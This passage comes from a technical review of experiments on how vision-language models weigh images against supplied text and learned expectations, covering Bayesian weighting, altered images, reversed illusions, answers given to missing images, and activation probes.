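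Bayes' rule divides this preference into the evidence and a prior preference $\pi_0$, the log-odds when the model has only the question:

$$s_J = \log \frac{P(t, v \mid a_T)}{P(t, v \mid a_V)} + \pi_0.$$

The next step assumes that the two sources are independent once the true answer is fixed. Two witnesses who have never spoken to each other meet this condition. A caption written by someone squinting at the same blurred photograph does not, because the blur could mislead the writer and the model in the same way, and adding their evidence would count one mistake twice. Under the assumption, the evidence splits into a text part $e_T$ and an image part $e_V$:

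$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0.$$

To measure the text evidence, the researchers run the model with the text and the question but no image, then subtract the prior preference from the resulting log-odds. They measure the image evidence the same way, with the image and the question but no text. All the quantities on the right-hand side therefore come from runs without the conflict between text and image.

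A real model may lean on one source more than this sum allows, so the full rule gives each source a weight:

$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

The ideal observer has weights of 1. The weights are fixed for a given model and dataset, while the evidence varies from item to item.

Suppose the caption describes the blue van as white, and the model has no prior preference between the colours. In log-odds for white, let the text evidence be +3 and the image evidence −2.5. The model would be 95% sure of white from the caption alone and 92% sure of blue from the photograph alone. An ideal observer adds the two to get +0.5, or 62% for white. A model with a text weight of 1.5 and an image weight of 0.7 gets 4.5 − 1.75 = 2.75, or 94% for white.

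Both observers answer "white", but the second, biased one is almost as confident as it would have been without the photograph. If the evidence values are accurate, "white" is correct in 62 of 100 such cases, so the biased model's confidence is 32 percentage points too high.

### How well the rule predicts real models

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 conflicts between an image and a text passage, using scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes such as traffic. In one, the document shows the invoice number 100001 and the passage gives it as 52479. The researchers blurred each image to six levels and replaced words in each passage with random ones at six levels, from none to all, making 36 versions of every conflict. Neither answer counted as correct, so the experiment measures which answer wins and by how much, but does not test calibration.

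They fitted the two weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the preferences on new items in the 25 versions in which both were. The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) in the preferences that each of three rules explained, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source is surer | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
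| Add the evidence with weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The poor result for the first rule suggests that these models blend the two sources instead of picking one. Letting the text's influence depend on the strength of the image evidence improved the fit by at most 0.001, so simply adding the two sources fits almost as well. For three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, values ranged from 0.76 to 0.87.

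The researchers also degraded the inputs in other ways, blacking out part of each image and rewriting each passage to be steadily vaguer. One passage first described a ski brand as clearly visible, then mentioned only partial lettering, and finally left the brand out. Weights from the first experiment predicted the new preferences about as well as newly fitted weights did. One departure from Bayes' rule was that the prior preference counted for only 53 to 66% of its proper value in Qwen3.5-4B.

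Other experiments also find reliability weighting, but in a less tidy form. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six open models estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence giving a range. All six gave the picture more weight when an ideal observer would, but the weight rose only 0.11 to 0.82 times as steeply as the ideal observer's. Between 39% and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the stated range. An average image weight of 0.3 can therefore come from a model that copies the text most of the time and reads the picture the rest.

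Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, ran similar estimation tasks on nine models, including closed ones. When comparing the lengths of two lines, many of the models gave a blurred picture less weight. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a written description and much less accurately from a picture, but when given both, it relied too much on the picture. Evidently, a model that is accurate with one source doesn't necessarily weight two sources well. Neither experiment recorded confidence.

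### Text-following without a strong bias towards text

The fitted weights change how to interpret the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported. In every model and dataset that Barua and colleagues tested, the average text evidence on undamaged inputs was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence. The text states an answer outright, while the model has to work one out from the image. When the text evidence is that much stronger, even an observer that weights both sources equally will usually follow the text.

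Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as images. The ratio was 0.96 to 1.27 for Gemma 3 and 1.06 to 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's average evidence was +4.8 from text and −1.7 from images. An ideal observer would give both a weight of 1, for a preference of about +3, or 95% for the text's answer. With the model's own weights the preference was +1, or 73%, so it still favoured the text despite its bias towards images.

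This makes text-following easier to explain, but it doesn't make it safe. The text evidence is how far the sentence moves the model when nothing contradicts it. A model that follows any text it is given will therefore show strong text evidence, and its weights can still look balanced, because their ratio measures only the extra bias that appears when both sources are present.

Nearly all the fitted weights on individual items were below 1, so the inflated weight of 1.5 in the van example is not typical. Unequal weights can still make confidence too high. On everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a text weight of 0.86 and an image weight of 0.59, which would give 75% for "white" instead of 62%. Qwen3.5-4B's weights of 0.43 for text and 0.76 for the image would reverse the answer, with 65% for "blue". Noise in the measured evidence may explain some of the shortfall below 1, because it pulls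 fitted weights towards zero.

### Trust in text or preference for a concept

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, corrected for that noise by asking each two-choice question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and treating the two results as repeated measurements. They tested four open models on 2,000 questions about photographs. In the conflict condition, a retrieved document gave a plausible wrong answer, such as another animal or the opposite spatial relation.

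Their trust index is the geometric mean of the odds in favour of the document's answer. An index of 1 favours neither source, and 3.72 corresponds to a 79% probability for the document's answer. The index shows which source the model favours, and the weights help to show whether it should favour that source.

The researchers also grouped questions into reversed pairs. For example, one question might show a photograph of a bus with a document that mentions a train, while the other shows a train with a document that mentions a bus. A model that answers "train" both times has followed the document once and the photograph once, and may simply be biased toward that answer. The last three columns give the share of the 816 pairs with each outcome.

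| Model | Trust index | Text weight | Image weight | Document both times | Photograph both times | Same concept both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 2.71 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 3.72 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 41% | 19% | 41% |

No model matched the ideal weights, and adding the evidence with weights of 1 explained only 35 to 56% of the variance. The two LLaVA models gave text too much weight relative to images, while InternVL3 gave it too little. Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced, and its slight preference for the photograph mostly reflects what it could read there.

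Basavaraj and Chandel attribute the last column to a preference for certain concepts, which would partly look like trust in text in a test without reversed pairs. The column is better read as an upper limit on the effect of that preference. Because each question has two possible answers, a model that follows each source once in a pair names the same concept both times, whatever the reason. LLaVA-1.6 followed the document on about 61% of the paired questions. A model that did so at random, with no preference for any concept, would name the same concept in about 47% of pairs, more than the 41% observed.

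With a correct document, the models answered 92 to 94% of questions correctly. When the document was false, they switched to its answer on between 35% (InternVL3) and 71% (LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B) of the questions they had answered correctly with a correct document. The researchers conclude that the original answers were not grounded in the image. But the models could often read the image, since using their no-document answers would have raised accuracy on these conflicts from 24% to about 68% for LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B and from 54% to about 73% for InternVL3. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, adopted the false answer on 34% of the questions it had answered correctly. The researchers could not compute weights for it because they did not have its token probabilities.

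Unlike Barua and colleagues, Basavaraj and Chandel also measured calibration. Across all the difficult conditions, the expected calibration error of the multiple-choice probabilities ranged from 0.16 for Qwen2-VL to 0.30 for LLaVA-1.6. Qwen2-VL also had the most even weights, as the theory would suggest. LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B doesn't fit this pattern, because its weights leaned most heavily towards text but its error was only 0.20. The figures also combine false documents with blurred and cropped images, so they don't isolate the effect of conflict.

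### From a preference to a confidence

An overseer could not yet use the log-odds that the rule predicts as a measure of confidence, because they compare only two answers supplied by the experimenter and ignore everything else the model might have said, including that the sources disagree. The probability left out can be large. In a check on Gemma 3, Barua and colleagues found that the two candidates together typically had a probability of about 0.00000003 at the point where their wording diverged, partly because the model tended to begin with a capital letter. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised the figure to 0.6.

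The scores also average the log-probability over each answer's tokens, to avoid penalising long answers. If two invoice numbers are each five tokens long and their total log-probabilities differ by 10, the score is 2, which converts to 88%. The model's odds between the two full numbers are actually over 20,000 to 1. The rule can therefore describe the direction and relative strength of preferences on this scale even if its percentages are wrong.

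When the models reasoned in writing before choosing, their choice matched the predicted side in 75 to 82% of cases, and in 82 to 94% of the cases with the strongest preferences. The researchers kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer after they swapped the option letters, so agreement on all questions could be lower. They did not ask the models how confident they were, and the derivation does not imply that stated confidence would follow the log-odds. They also did not vary the prior preference. Vankadaru and DuTell varied it directly and found that image clarity and learned expectation add up in a similar way but explain little about individual decisions.

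### If one source may simply be false

The basic rule doesn't allow for the possibility that the caption belongs to a different van. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of research on perception, likewise criticizes classic models of human cue combination for assuming that all the signals have a single cause. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, added the possibility of separate causes. Nineteen people reported where a flash and a simultaneous tone came from, and the model observer estimated both positions along with the probability that they had a common source. This model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for one that always merged the two signals. The further apart the flash and tone were, the less the flash affected where people heard the tone.

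The same idea can be applied to the van. Suppose the evidence of +3 takes the caption at face value, but one caption in five is about some other van and is equally likely to say "white" or "blue". At face value, the caption says "white" with probability 0.95 if the van is white and 0.05 if it is blue. Allowing for the mix-ups, the probabilities become

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14.$$

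The text evidence drops from +3 to about +1.8. Added to the image evidence of −2.5, this gives "white" a probability of 34%, so the ideal answer is now "blue" with 66% confidence. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the photograph is the wrong one, the image evidence weakens too, and the probability of "white" rises to 54%. Doubt about one source shifts belief towards the other, and doubt about both brings confidence closer to 50%.

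If the model had already discounted the caption when reading it alone, its text evidence would have been +1.8 from the start, and the ordinary sum would have given the same 34%. In this simple case, the new hypothesis corrects the size of the evidence without changing the adding rule. It also gives an updated probability that the caption is about another van, which the sum cannot provide. With only the caption in doubt, that probability falls from 20% to 12% when the photograph agrees with the caption and rises to 52% when the two conflict, so an overseer who learned of the 52% would know which record to check.

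An implausible message can also be evidence that its source is unreliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes Bayesian models in which a statement such as "the Earth is flat" lowers the probability that the speaker is reliable. An ideal observer should likewise trust a caption less if it claims that the van is made of glass, even before looking at the photograph.

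Basavaraj and Chandel tried a crude version of this reasoning, withholding any answer that changed when they removed the documents. With false documents, InternVL3 answered 62% of the questions and got 82% of those right, compared with 54% when it answered everything. But when the document was correct and the image heavily blurred, they withheld about half the answers, although 95 to 97% of them had been right. An ideal observer would also consider how clear the image is. If blur cut the image evidence for the blue van from −2.5 to −0.3, the disagreement would raise the probability of a misplaced caption only from 20% to 22%.

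## Experiments in which the image contradicts what the model expects

Testing a conflict with learned expectation takes more preparation than testing a conflict with supplied text, because the experimenter needs an image that contradicts the expectation and some evidence that the model had learned it. Most of these experiments record only the model's answer, not any measure of its confidence.

### Building images that defy expectation

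Many of the test images come from three collections. WHOOPS contains synthetic pictures of scenes that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. ViLP has 300 questions, each with two computer-generated images that show an unlikely answer. Visual CounterFact changes the colour of everyday objects, as in a blue strawberry, or reverses the usual relative sizes of two objects.

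Vankadaru and DuTell took 500 conflicts from WHOOPS, 600 from ViLP and 1,220 from Visual CounterFact, 2,320 in all. They kept an item for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer without the image, which left 2,121 items for LLaVA-NeXT but only 1,133 for Qwen2.5-VL. Without this rule, about half of the images shown to Qwen2.5-VL would not have contradicted what it expected.

### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

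Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered well-known details in images. They used an image generator to give 23 kinds of bird a third leg and 68 kinds of mammal a fifth, and checked the results by hand. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars on flags and removed pieces from chessboards. Five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) then had to count the legs, stripes, stars and pieces.

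Every model answered every question correctly on 66 unmodified images, but mean accuracy was 17.05% on the altered set. That mean is slightly inflated because its illusion score includes original illusions, for which the textbook answer is right, as well as altered ones. If the illusion score includes only altered illusions, the average over the seven tasks is about 13%.

| Altered subject | Mean accuracy of the five models |
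|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 26% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Classic illusions with the answer reversed | 24% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22% |

The models may have scored 100% on normal images without counting, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" from memory. The fall to 17% on altered images therefore combines the effects of relying on expectation and being unable to count legs or grid lines. Two other results suggest that expectation is the larger cause. About 76% of all answers on the altered set matched the expected wrong answer, whereas ordinary miscounts would vary more. And when Vo and colleagues removed the background, a cue that helps a model recognise the subject,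 accuracy rose to 38% and the share of expected wrong answers fell to 35%. A plain background may also make things easier to count, so some of that gain may not come from weaker expectation.

Direct questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" did not help much. The models answered correctly for 25% of altered images, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them to double-check or to rely only on the image improved accuracy marginally. Showing them examples such as five-legged pumas did not help, and some of the reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid.

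Vo and colleagues call the models overconfident, partly because o4-mini, when given tools for cropping and zooming, used them on only 30% of the questions. This behaviour only hints at overconfidence, because they did not compare any confidence signal with accuracy. They ran each experiment five times, and mean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. If individual answers were equally stable, checking whether repeated answers agreed would not have revealed these errors.

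### Illusions with the answer reversed

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model can answer "equal" by measuring the circles or by recognising a famous picture. To tell these apart, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, made the two circles unequal and kept the surrounding ones. They made similar changes to 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation.

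They also made control images without the surrounding pattern. If a model misses the difference between two bare circles, poor vision is enough to explain the error. Each question came in two opposite forms, "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and a model scored only if it answered both correctly. The table gives accuracy for five of the fifteen models. The last column shows the drop in accuracy on illusions divided by the drop on controls, which Sun and colleagues call the illusion multiplier.

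| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

The effect of expectation is clearest in GPT-5, which detected the altered sizes, colours and angles in about half of the controls but almost never in the illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B missed most of them even without the illusion, so its failures are weak evidence about expectation. The multiplier is hard to interpret alone because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have low values, but Haiku got half of the altered illusions right and Qwen one in seven.

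The paired questions also show that a common check for doubt, reversing the question to see whether the model's answers agree, can fail. Across all the image types, GPT-5 gave logically consistent answers to 92% of the pairs, but in 31% of all pairs its answers were consistent and wrong. About a third of the pairs that passed the check were therefore wrong.

For the size illusions, Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore world knowledge and judge only what was visible. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on the altered illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. They conclude that the model could see the difference all along. The results support this only weakly, because the correct answer is "same" for every original and "different" for every altered version, so a model that switched its usual answer would get similar scores. The change in answers did depend on the illusion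 pattern, since accuracy on the original controls stayed at 100%.

### Image clarity and strength of expectation

The experiments above compare normal images with altered ones, whereas Vankadaru and DuTell asked what decides whether the image's answer or the expected one wins within a set of conflicts. They degraded the images with blur and noise, and measured how strongly each model favoured the expected answer without the image. Most of their results come from WHOOPS, which gave 391 to 425 valid conflicts per model. On clean images, the eleven open models favoured the image's answer over the expected one in 64% (Emu3-Chat) to 82% (Idefics2-8B) of conflicts.

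They fitted the rule

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{1-P(\text{image wins})} = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c,$$

where $\tau$ stands for clarity and $\pi$ for the strength of the expectation in log-odds. Clarity is 1 for a clean image and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for one with blur of radius $\sigma$. For LLaVA-1.5, $a$ was 0.31 and $b$ was 0.22. If the image has a 73% chance of winning when clean, a blur radius of 8 lowers that to about 43%. Raising $\pi$ by one unit, which multiplies the odds of the expected answer without the image by 2.7, lowers it only to 69%.

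Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3-12B, the interval for the expectation weight included zero. The two effects were also roughly additive, as in cue combination. In the seven models with blur applied at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the image's influence by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the expectation was weak, medium or strong.

Blur has this effect only if it remains after the model's preprocessing. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, clarity seemed to have almost no influence on this model. A test of whether confidence falls on degraded images could go wrong in the same way if the image is hardly degraded by the time the model processes it.

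To test whether expectation causes the outcome, they varied the expectation while keeping the item the same, using three LLaVA models. Adding a sentence that began "Normally, the object is..." and ended with the expected answer cut the share of answers that followed the image from about 74% to between 16% and 19%. This drop was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the strengthened expectation could explain, so the sentence also acted as text that contradicts the image. A prefix that called the image unusual raised the share slightly, to between 76% and 79%.

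These effects are reliable on average but predict single cases poorly. Together the two factors explained 3 to 10% of the held-out deviance, a measure of prediction error on items left out of the fit. Their AUROC for predicting whether the model would follow the image or its expectation was 0.60 to 0.71. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a deployed system could measure expectation in advance and flag the questions on which the model is most likely to override the image. With AUROCs this low, such flags would miss many overridden images and raise many false alarms.

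### Edits to the contradicting object

In the pirate picture, only the eagle contradicts the expectation. Vankadaru and DuTell used segmentation software to outline such objects, then edited the object, everything else, or an area of the same size elsewhere. Blurring only the object lowered the margin in favour of the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. Turning the object grey reversed the preference in 6 to 11% of the cases where a model had favoured the image's answer, across the nine models for which this was counted. A grey patch of the same size elsewhere did so in at most about 2%.

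Sharpening an object that was already clear, or raising its contrast, did not make models follow the image over their expectations more often. Cropping the picture to the object made eight of nine models follow the image less often. Restoring the object in a heavily blurred picture increased how often models followed the image by 10 to 35 points. So when a model gives the expected answer despite a clean picture, improving the picture is unlikely to correct the answer. A clear picture also doesn't guarantee that the model's answer came from the picture.

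The pattern held only partly for ordinary photographs. NaturalBench pairs each yes-or-no question with two photographs that have opposite answers, and on this benchmark the object no longer outweighed the rest of the image. The model's expectation there is mostly a bias toward answering "yes" or "no" and involves little knowledge about the object.

### Three frontier models

In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell ran the behavioural tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, with about 300 valid WHOOPS conflicts for each. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that matched the image. The two columns for crops use only 41 to 58 items per model.

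| Model | Clean image | Strong blur | Strong noise | Cropped to the object | Cropped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 79% | 83% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 88% | 91% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 92% | 90% | 51% |

The frontier models did much better than the open ones, but the comparison is rough because the two groups were scored differently. The open models were scored by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, while the frontier models wrote their own replies. Between 10% and 12% of those replies to clean images matched neither answer and were excluded. If all the excluded replies were wrong, the rates in the first column would be about 80 to 85%.

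Clarity mattered for all three models, but the evidence that expectation mattered is weaker. Most of the services returned no token probabilities, so the researchers used the open models' average expectation as a stand-in. The weight on this stand-in was reliably positive only for GPT-6.1 Sol.

On these counts, GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rises from 10% on clean conflicts to 24% under strong blur, so a calibrated model would lower its average confidence by about 14 percentage points. Vankadaru and DuTell did not ask the model to state its confidence, so it is unknown whether its confidence fell.

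### How expectation enters the answer

Models sometimes follow the image rather than their expectations. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on images of recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. The models gave the colour shown at least 86% of the time when asked about the object in the picture, such as a strawberry. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they were right only 18 to 56% of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the picture instead. The colour of a whole object is much harder to miss than a fifth leg, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of Vo and colleagues.

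Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. They switched off 2.5 to 4.8% of each network's attention heads, all in its later half. When the question asked for the usual colour, 68 to 96% of answers changed to the colour shown. When it asked about the picture, at most 7.5% changed. In these models, then, the colour shown is the default, and the usual colour depends on a few later heads. The experiment covered only cases in which the prompt asked for the usual colour and the model gave it, so it doesn't establish whether the same heads are involved when a model says "red" about a blue strawberry without being asked for what is typical.

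Vankadaru and DuTell studied the opposite set of heads, those that write the image's answer. They found that evidence about the object reaches the position where the model produces its answer between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. On seven of the eight architectures, switching off the top 20 heads reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Tripling the heads' deviation from their average output corrected 12 to 33% of the answers in which the model had overridden the image. That fix was also fragile, since on ViLP it worked better than the same change to randomly chosen heads on only five of nine models.

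The evidence followed the same pathway whether the image matched or contradicted the model's expectation. This suggests that a conflict does not activate a separate pathway, so a monitor designed to detect conflicts would have to read the information carried by the shared one.

### Evidence that survives being overridden

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether models still encode what an image shows when they favour the expected answer. The researchers gave ten open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, images such as a blue banana and sorted the items by whether "blue" or "yellow" had the higher score at the final layer. If the models favoured "yellow" because they had failed to detect the blue, their activations should contain less trace of it than when they favoured "blue".

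Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how far the activations for a blue banana differed from those for a yellow one. The difference was about as large when a model's answer followed expectation as when it followed the image, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Probes trained to detect the visual attribute reached an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each network and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the two kinds of case. The researchers acknowledge that the probes might be detecting features that accompany the colour instead of the colour itself.

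They also tested whether the models use this information. Replacing the activations for the blue banana with those for the yellow one, partway through the network, changed 60 to 84% of outputs from the image's answer to the expected one in the nine models tested. Replacing only the activations at the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, and replacing only those at the text tokens had almost none. The models therefore held the image information and used it, though this experiment mostly covers cases where they had originally given the image's answer.

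Other results fit this account. Vo and colleagues report that a probe on image encoders identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The five models they tested are closed, so the probe must have used encoders from other models. On NaturalBench conflicts, Vankadaru and DuTell read the favoured answer from a middle layer of three LLaVA models. This answer agreed with the image 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points more often than the final answer did, so in a small share of cases the later layers moved the answer away from the image.

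### From readable evidence to a warning

If a model answers "yellow" but its activations still encode the different colour shown in the image, someone with access to those activations could in principle detect a conflict that the reply does not show. This would be most useful when the model favours "yellow" by a wide margin, because when the margin is narrow, the answer probability already indicates uncertainty.

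The strength of the surviving visual evidence would not be enough to warn of an error. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that it predicted which answer won with an AUROC of 0.528, barely above chance, because a probe can read "blue" equally well whether the model answers correctly or not. The warning would have to come from a mismatch between the probe and the answer, such as the probe reading "blue" while the model answers "yellow". Detecting that mismatch requires knowing in advance to check colour, which is easy in an experiment on bananas and much harder for an open-ended question about a scan. None of the decoding experiments measured how often such a mismatch would catch an error or wrongly flag a correct answer.

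Vankadaru and DuTell came closer to a usable measure of doubt. They compared the scores of two candidate answers, known in advance, at the model's middle layers. On WHOOPS, this comparison predicted which of the two the model would output with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on the three LLaVA models, but only 0.54 on Fuyu-8B and 0.58 on Qwen2.5-VL. It does not estimate whether the model's answer is right.

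They also tested the second of these on NaturalBench, by ranking answers by the size of the margin and averaging the error rate over every level of coverage, so lower scores are better. The middle-layer margin scored 0.35 to 0.37, the final margin 0.34 to 0.36, and a random order 0.42 to 0.44. The middle-layer margin therefore predicted errors no better than the final margin. In a test on LLaVA-NeXT alone, a trained probe did better than the untrained reading, scoring 0.09 against 0.23 on ViLP and 0.14 against 0.19 on WHOOPS. That comparison doesn't show whether the probe would also beat the model's final answer probability.

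## Experiments with missing, degraded or ambiguous images

In the pirate and van examples, the model has good evidence for two different answers. Other inputs give it too little evidence for any single answer, because the image is missing, is too degraded to read or fits several descriptions equally well. A missing image is the easiest case to score, because the right response is to say there is no image.

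### Images that never arrived

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses "mirage" to mean an answer that describes, without expressing doubt, an image the model never received. This differs from hallucination, which usually means adding false details to a real input. If a user asks what kind of fracture an X-ray shows but the upload has failed, a reply that names a fracture looks just like one based on a real X-ray.

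The researchers sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, birds, circuit diagrams and satellite views. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty, and every other reply counted as a mirage. The frontier models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

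Instructing models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the chat interfaces to similar rates. Software often adds such a line automatically, so a pipeline that loses the file but keeps the line could trigger the failure.

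Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. The variety of diagnoses suggests that repeated sampling might expose some mirages, though not when a model answers "parrot" ten times out of ten. The researchers propose comparing a system's answers with and without the image, and distrusting the system if they hardly differ.

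These rates measure how often replies express doubt in words. Nobody asked the models for a numerical confidence score, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration error.

### Correct answers without the image

Mirages are often correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That ratio overstates the problem because it includes answers a model could get right by guessing. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images and 76% with them, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

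Good calibration doesn't show that a model used the image. If GPT-5.1 gave each of those answers 48% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated on average, yet a user who thought it had examined the image would be misled. A separate test is needed to establish where the accuracy comes from.

The way an experimenter removes the image also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues compared removing the image without telling GPT-5.1 with telling it the image was missing and asking for its best guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 and lower in five.

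The researchers infer that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the clues in the question. Without that instruction, it behaves as if an image were there and exploits regularities in the benchmark that people have not noticed. The experiment compared only answers, so this explanation of the mechanism is a guess. The result still affects the conflict experiments, because experimenters may measure a different learned expectation if they tell the model that the image is missing.

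To see how far such regularities go, the researchers fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model they compared and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. A model can therefore score well on ReXVQA, and be well calibrated on it, without seeing the X-rays. The result is not evidence that the small model knows more radiology than the radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, and it does not prove that the frontier models ignored the images.

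One remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74 to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15%, down from 62% and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The new scores probably understate the models' ability to use images, because the filter removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

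### Two possible causes of mirages

A model could produce a mirage by answering from the question's wording alone, or by forming something like an internal picture and answering from that. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call the first textual biases and the second spurious images. They looked for evidence of both in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, in cases where the image was present.

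They first asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, because the image had apparently made no difference. They labelled it as not mirage-like if the reply without the image stated that an image was needed. Slightly rewording some questions changed the label, producing pairs of nearly identical questions about the same image with opposite labels.

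On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, linear probes trained on such pairs identified the label from the models' activations 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. Chance is 50%, and a classifier that used only the words of the reply reached about 60%. On two other benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes were right 57 to 68% of the time. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the radiology mirages are mostly spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both types, which makes a single probe less accurate.

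For further evidence, they measured how much the text of a question helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the mean was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text typically made the correct answer about three times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less probable. Radiology mirages therefore can't come simply from text that gives away the answer.

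That still leaves other explanations, such as text that suggests a wrong answer. Training the probes only on questions that seem to need the image also left accuracy at about 60%, which counts against the theory that mixing the two types lowers it. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the division a hypothesis and did not intervene on the activations to test it. They also report up to 98% accuracy for probes that use the difference between activations with and without the image. Those figures are harder to interpret because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image, and the probes may partly be detecting that.

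Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation that covers both types. Let $A$ be the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The best possible model that ignores images has a training loss that exceeds the overall optimum by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

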